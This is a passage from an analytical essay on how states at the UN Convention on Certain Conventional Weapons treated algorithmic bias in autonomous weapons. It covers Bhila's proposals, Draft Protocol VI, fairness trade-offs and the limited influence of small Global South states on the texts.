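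The narrower American wording would not have covered software that misreads an unfamiliar gesture of surrender. Fighters who surrender are not civilians, but the law protects them too.

Ukraine also connected bias to humanitarian law, but drew the opposite conclusion. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, it argued that mitigating bias is one of the precautions armies have to take in attack and defence, and that precautions are "a duty, not an option". Ukraine was fighting a large war and has used face recognition to identify enemies, so its support for the strictest verb also fits poorly with a division between military powers and other states.

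Türkiye accepted the draft because it treated bias mitigation as a continuing technical effort and did not guarantee a result. Mozambique wanted to keep the bias paragraph, and Mexico cited possible algorithmic bias as a reason to test weapons in realistic conditions. Stop Killer Robots spoke of sexism, racism and ableism, and said the response must include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The states' proposals on the bias paragraph were mostly about verbs and qualifiers. In these exchanges, the United States, Ukraine, Peru and Panama did not propose naming any group of people.

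In den Bosch, the chair, circulated a revised draft on 3 September and did not mention the bias paragraphs when presenting its main changes. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on "reliability and bias" and hoped they would be kept. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next evening, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

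Armenia's remark shows that the safeguards were still in the text a day before adoption, but they could have changed during the last night of bargaining. According to the United Nations, in den Bosch presented the report to states the following week and described "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" without singling out bias. The debates therefore don't show whether the word "prevent" stayed in the text after the American objection, and they contain no sign that references to race or gender were added at the end.

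A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that the elements create no new legal obligations and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data sets. If other states take the same view, outsiders will find it hard to check whether an army has done anything about bias, because data sets are one of the main places to look for it.

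The November 2026 review conference did not decide whether any rule on bias would be legally binding. Jurist reports that the expert group will draft the provisions before recommending either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Ukraine's "must" would mean much more in a protocol than in a framework. Delegations that want race, gender or disability in the text have two more years to propose it, but a single state can still keep the words out under the consensus rule.

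## Priority, prevention and the Global South's part in the talks

Bhila wants the talks to treat bias as a more serious problem than the spread of autonomous weapons, incidental deaths or acquisition by terrorists, mainly because correcting a discriminatory algorithm takes longer than apologising for an occasional mistake. Bhila's evidence comes from two Google products. A 2021 study found that Google Translate turned Indonesian sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", and Bhila reports the same bias in 2023. Google Photos once labelled a black couple as gorillas. Google removed the label but years later still had not properly fixed the problem.

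### Repairs and apologies

A government can apologise for a biased strike as quickly as for any other, but an apology does not fix the weapon. A fairer test would compare the time needed to correct a bias with the time needed to correct another problem, such as a faulty sensor, but Bhila gives no figures for this. Some developers have also been faster than Google, as the retest of Microsoft's face software showed. Google's workaround was quicker than a repair, and an army could likewise switch off a function or stop using a weapon.

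Proliferation is probably a longer-lasting problem than bias, because a developer can update or withdraw biased software, but nobody can easily recall weapons that armed groups already hold. Small states worry about this as well as military powers. In *Strained missions*, a study of diplomats from small states, Bhila (2024) writes that these states raised proliferation and use by armed groups in most of their proposals. They have reason to worry, since insurgents in some of the poorest parts of Africa already use advanced drones, according to ISS Africa's *Is Africa the next frontier for autonomous weapons?*. ISS Africa also cites a Drone Wars UK estimate that armed drones killed nearly 1,000 civilians in Africa in 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024.

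Delegations may also have covered biased errors already, under the heading of "unintended engagements". Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, quotes the US defence department's definition, which includes force against people whom "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". A civilian whom biased software mistakes for a fighter fits that definition. Bias is one cause of such attacks, so giving it priority over them would rank a cause above its effect. But the heading doesn't show who is hit, and an army could reduce the total number of unintended engagements while one minority still suffered nearly all of them.

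The best reply on Bhila's behalf is that biased errors are systematic and fall on the same people each time. Suppose 1,000 civilians pass a weapon's sensor in a day and the software wrongly flags one of them. If the error is random, each person runs a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the software always mistakes a walking frame for a rifle, the one person who uses a frame is certain to be flagged and the other 999 are safe. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the biased weapon is far more dangerous to that person, as is every other weapon that runs the same software.

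Systematic errors are also easier to foresee, which matters legally. SIPRI notes that international humanitarian law gives armies some discretion in describing their targets, but argues that an unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable, systematic errors would fall outside that discretion. This is a good reason to give bias its own heading in the documents, but it doesn't show that bias should be placed above proliferation. The two problems also make each other worse, since a weapon that changes hands may end up among people its developers never considered.

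### The four proposals

Bhila wants the outcome documents to address preexisting, technical and emergent bias, to name the groups at risk, and to require states to prevent bias, not just reduce it. Bhila also wants states to consult the people the weapons would endanger.

If a rule named specific groups, developers would know what to test for. Katherine Chandler, a consultant to UNIDIR, expected the institute to recommend a "gender audit" of military AI, according to Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021). Developers would check data sets and algorithms for different results by gender, age, race and ability. But no list will be complete. SIPRI also mentions social class, language and culture, so a rule would need an open-ended phrase to cover people the drafters had not thought of.

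Bhila's model for consultation is a draft of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which would give the people a system may affect a say when states assess its risks. This is harder to arrange for weapons, because an army can hardly ask civilians in a country it may attack how its software should recognise them. It could consult disability organisations or people who know the region, and SIPRI suggests including gender and cultural advisers in development teams.

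Bhila also cites the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, on the risk that remote biometric identification will discriminate by sex, ethnicity, age or disability. Neither law would govern the weapons, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence. Bhila does not mention these exclusions. Negotiators can still borrow wording from the two laws, but the laws also show that European governments exempted their armed forces from detailed rules against AI discrimination.

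Bhila is more critical of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which allows developers to give some risks low priority, especially those they cannot eliminate. A developer who is unlikely to suffer from racial bias may not regard it as urgent, so Bhila wants the people at risk to help set priorities.

### Draft Protocol VI as a model

The closest thing to a model rule is Article 3, section 3, of the United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). Each party "shall ensure" that its weapons do not depend on data sets that "can perpetuate or amplify social biases", among them bias by gender or race. Bhila discusses the draft alongside papers from 2021 and lists eight sponsors, but the official document is dated 9 August 2022 and lists eleven, including El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan, which Bhila omits. Eight of the ten states behind the 2021 joint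 paper on social bias therefore supported the draft, one more than Bhila's list implies.

The rule is strict because "shall ensure" requires a result, whereas the expert group's 2023 report only encouraged efforts. The word "can" makes it stricter still, since almost any large dataset about people can perpetuate some bias. Read literally, the rule might forbid any weapon trained on such data.

The draft's provision on bias is too narrow for Bhila's purposes because it covers data sets but not bias that comes from a weapon's design or from its use in a new country. Article 4 partly fills this gap by requiring states to review weapons again when modification or self-learning changes their effects. Article 5 requires safeguards against proliferation and terrorist acquisition, so the sponsors place bias alongside those risks without ranking them.

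Some states had already opposed the phrase about social biases in September 2021. According to Global Observatory, their reasons included the need for more research to establish whether AI systems are biased. This is stronger evidence of resistance than the May 2023 dispute, in which Bhila reports no open objection, although Chandler does not name the states. Chandler acknowledged that there was less research on military systems than on civilian ones but did not think this justified ignoring the risk.

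### Whether states can prevent bias

Mexico asked for prevention in May 2023, and Bhila adopts the demand, though the article's conclusion also uses the word "mitigation". Kgomosotho makes the legal case for prevention. Human rights treaties require states to eliminate discrimination, and Kgomosotho argues that "bias mitigation" turns this duty into a matter of degree. Under that standard, a state could keep using a discriminatory system as long as the system was less biased than the last one and the state could show that it had tried to reduce the bias.

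Bias cannot technically be fully prevented, at least in software that has to make judgments about people. SIPRI concludes that bias "cannot be entirely removed", and Bruun and Bo call eliminating it "a nearly impossible task". Many military systems build on general models that private companies trained, and the developers may not know where an army will use them. Companies can also keep the training data secret from buyers. Some officials told SIPRI's researchers that they would never buy a system without access to that data, but it is unclear how many states would insist on it.

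Another obstacle is mathematical, because two reasonable meanings of "unbiased" can conflict. Software might detect 90% of fighters and wrongly flag 1% of civilians in each of two communities of 1,000 people, the first with 100 fighters and the second with 10.

| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 9 | about 10 |
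| Share of flagged people who are civilians | 9% | 52% |

The software has equal error rates in both communities, so it is fair by that measure, but someone it flags in the second community is more likely than not to be a civilian. If the developers raised the threshold there to make a flag equally reliable in both places, the error rates would no longer match. The software cannot be equal on both measures unless it is perfect or the communities contain the same share of fighters. A rule that required the prevention of bias would therefore have to specify which inequality to prevent.

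States can still prevent much of the harm by limiting where they use the weapons and what they target. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted opposed using AI-enabled autonomous weapons in populated areas. Most also favoured restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, which rules out people. The software might still be biased, but it would not be used to judge anyone's behaviour. A demand to prevent harm from bias is therefore more workable than a demand to prevent bias itself, and it answers part of Kgomosotho's complaint because it requires a result.

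The claim that the law already requires eliminating bias is less secure. International humanitarian law prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but SIPRI describes its application to targeting as unsettled. Armies have an undisputed duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and they can breach it through negligence, without intending to discriminate. This duty gives states a firmer basis for requiring tests and limits.

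### The objection to an unbiased weapon

Many campaigners would reject an autonomous weapon even if it treated every group alike. Bhila reports that the G15, a group of small states from the Global South, values human control of force for its own sake, whether or not a machine could distinguish civilians from combatants. Anyone who holds this view has reason to be wary of making bias the main issue, because developers might then present better training data as the solution.

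Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, adds that bias can be deliberate, since armies could program a machine to attack people with certain markers of identity. Acheson cites press reports that officers using Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting human targets in Gaza, checked only that the person was male. One source said this took about 20 seconds. Lavender recommends targets and does not fire, but an autonomous weapon could apply the same criterion. Acheson asks why states do not simply keep AI out of military systems.

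Supporters of the weapons answer that soldiers are biased too. According to ISS Africa, supporters expect greater precision from machines, which do not tire or hate. Bruun and Bo agree that armed forces were making deadly decisions based on prejudiced assumptions long before AI. A weapon with some bias could therefore in principle do less harm than the people it replaced, though supporters would have to show this for a particular weapon and place. Bhila's article does not address this dispute, so its proposals offer little to people who want to prohibit the weapons.

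### Membership and attendance

Bhila argues that the states most exposed to biased weapons have the least influence on the rules. Bhila points out that small states often lack the means to detect such weapons or defend against them, and that many have internal conflicts in which foreign powers already use drones. The software would mostly come from developers in other countries.

Many of these states do not belong to the CCW. The article gives "126 state parties, four of which were signatories", which confuses parties with signatories, states that have signed a treaty but not yet joined it. Bhila explained the figures more clearly to RSIL in 2023, giving 126 parties plus four signatories. Those 130 states included 26 from Africa, fewer than half of the continent's 54. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*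 now lists 128 parties.

Bhila also writes that 65 UN members are not parties to the CCW. The UN has 193 members, and two of the CCW's parties, the Holy See and Palestine, are not UN members. With 126 parties, 69 UN members were outside the treaty, so the figure of 65 is right only if the four signatories are counted as parties. With 128 parties, the number outside is 67.

The Caribbean figures are less reliable. Bhila names five of "24 states" as parties to the CCW, but the Caribbean has only 13 independent island states, so that count must include territories or mainland countries. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* also lists Trinidad and Tobago and St Vincent and the Grenadines, which Bhila omits, so at least seven of the 13 island states now belong.

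At the session of 15 to 19 May 2023, Bhila saw only five African delegations: Algeria, Cameroon, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and South Africa. Algeria and South Africa spoke briefly, and the other three did not speak. Cuba, the one Caribbean state whose contributions Bhila mentions, spoke several times. UN recordings can confirm who spoke, but the count of silent delegations depends on Bhila's observation. The session also covered only one week, though the longer record is similar. Bhila told RSIL that 17 African states had contributed at least once since 2017.

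### Being in the room and changing the text

Bhila distinguishes representation from substantive equality. A state can join the treaty, attend the meetings and speak, and still see none of its concerns in the final report. The consensus rule makes this likely. A small state could threaten to block a weak report, but Bhila writes that its diplomat would take a serious risk by doing so without approval from home. Russia and the United States, he writes, face little political risk when they block.

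Staffing is another obstacle. For *Strained missions*, Bhila interviewed ten diplomats from small states, each their country's only disarmament specialist in Geneva. A delegate from a weapons-producing country asked one of them, who was responsible for the whole report, which paragraph they were responsible for. Bhila told RSIL that Zimbabwe had 12 people in Geneva to cover every subject, and that the organisers had printed the 2023 draft report only in English, although much of Africa uses French.

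The interviews also show that exclusion by military powers is only part of the explanation. Some governments had more urgent concerns, and one diplomat called autonomous weapons "far-fetched" as a priority. Others dropped issues in return for support on trade and development. An African diplomat in New York who raised gender inequality in disarmament received a strong warning from their own government. Money does not guarantee influence over the text, since Canada also failed to get its list of characteristics into the 2023 report.

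Regional meetings gave smaller states more control. In February 2023 Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén communiqué, committing themselves to work for a binding instrument. The Caribbean states followed in September with the CARICOM declaration, in which they opposed any use of the weapons that would worsen discrimination on grounds including race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion, gender and age. Delegations had failed to get this kind of list in Geneva four months earlier. No military power could veto the declaration, but it does not bind the states that build the weapons.

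### How far small states changed the discussion

Bhila gives small states more credit in *Strained missions* than in the article on bias. Bhila writes that they "managed to evolve discussions" between 2017 and 2024 to address their concerns, including algorithmic bias, but also repeats that governments have pushed bias to the margins. Both statements can be true if small states had more effect on what delegations discussed than on what delegations agreed to write down, and the record up to 2023 is consistent with this.

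Bhila credits the G15 with much of the change. Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines began working together in 2020, and by January 2024 the group had 15 members from several regions. They pooled expertise that none could easily have assembled alone. One diplomat told Bhila that the United States took Palestine's arguments very seriously even though Palestine's delegation consisted of one woman.

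According to Bhila, Draft Protocol VI also forced the large powers to present their own ideas as draft articles. The timing fits, since the United States and several allies submitted draft articles in March 2023, seven months after the date on the protocol. But the two texts are similar mostly in form. The American and allied text, United Nations (2023), presents its articles as ways to satisfy existing humanitarian law, while the small states wanted a new treaty. Bhila's evidence of influence is an interview with one diplomat, who called the articles "the American way of extending their hand". The Americans may have had other reasons for writing draft articles.

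Small states also had wealthy allies. In March 2024, Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay joined Austria, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg in a working paper on bias in autonomous weapons. Kgomosotho criticises its language of mitigation, but ten governments had now devoted a whole paper to the subject. Bhila's account of the subject's neglect ends in 2023, so it could not include this paper.

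African states became more visible in 2026. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 states to over 70 during the March session, after a group of African states and others joined the call. By September, 76 states supported it, 70 of them parties to the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *Strained missions*, Bhila had dismissed regional blocs as places for pledging political solidarity, but here a regional statement helped raise support from a minority of the parties to a majority.

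The African Group endorsed the text as a basis for negotiations, but African delegations do not appear to have done much of the drafting. Automated Decision Research names no African state among the most active speakers in March. The text the group endorsed still did not mention race or gender.
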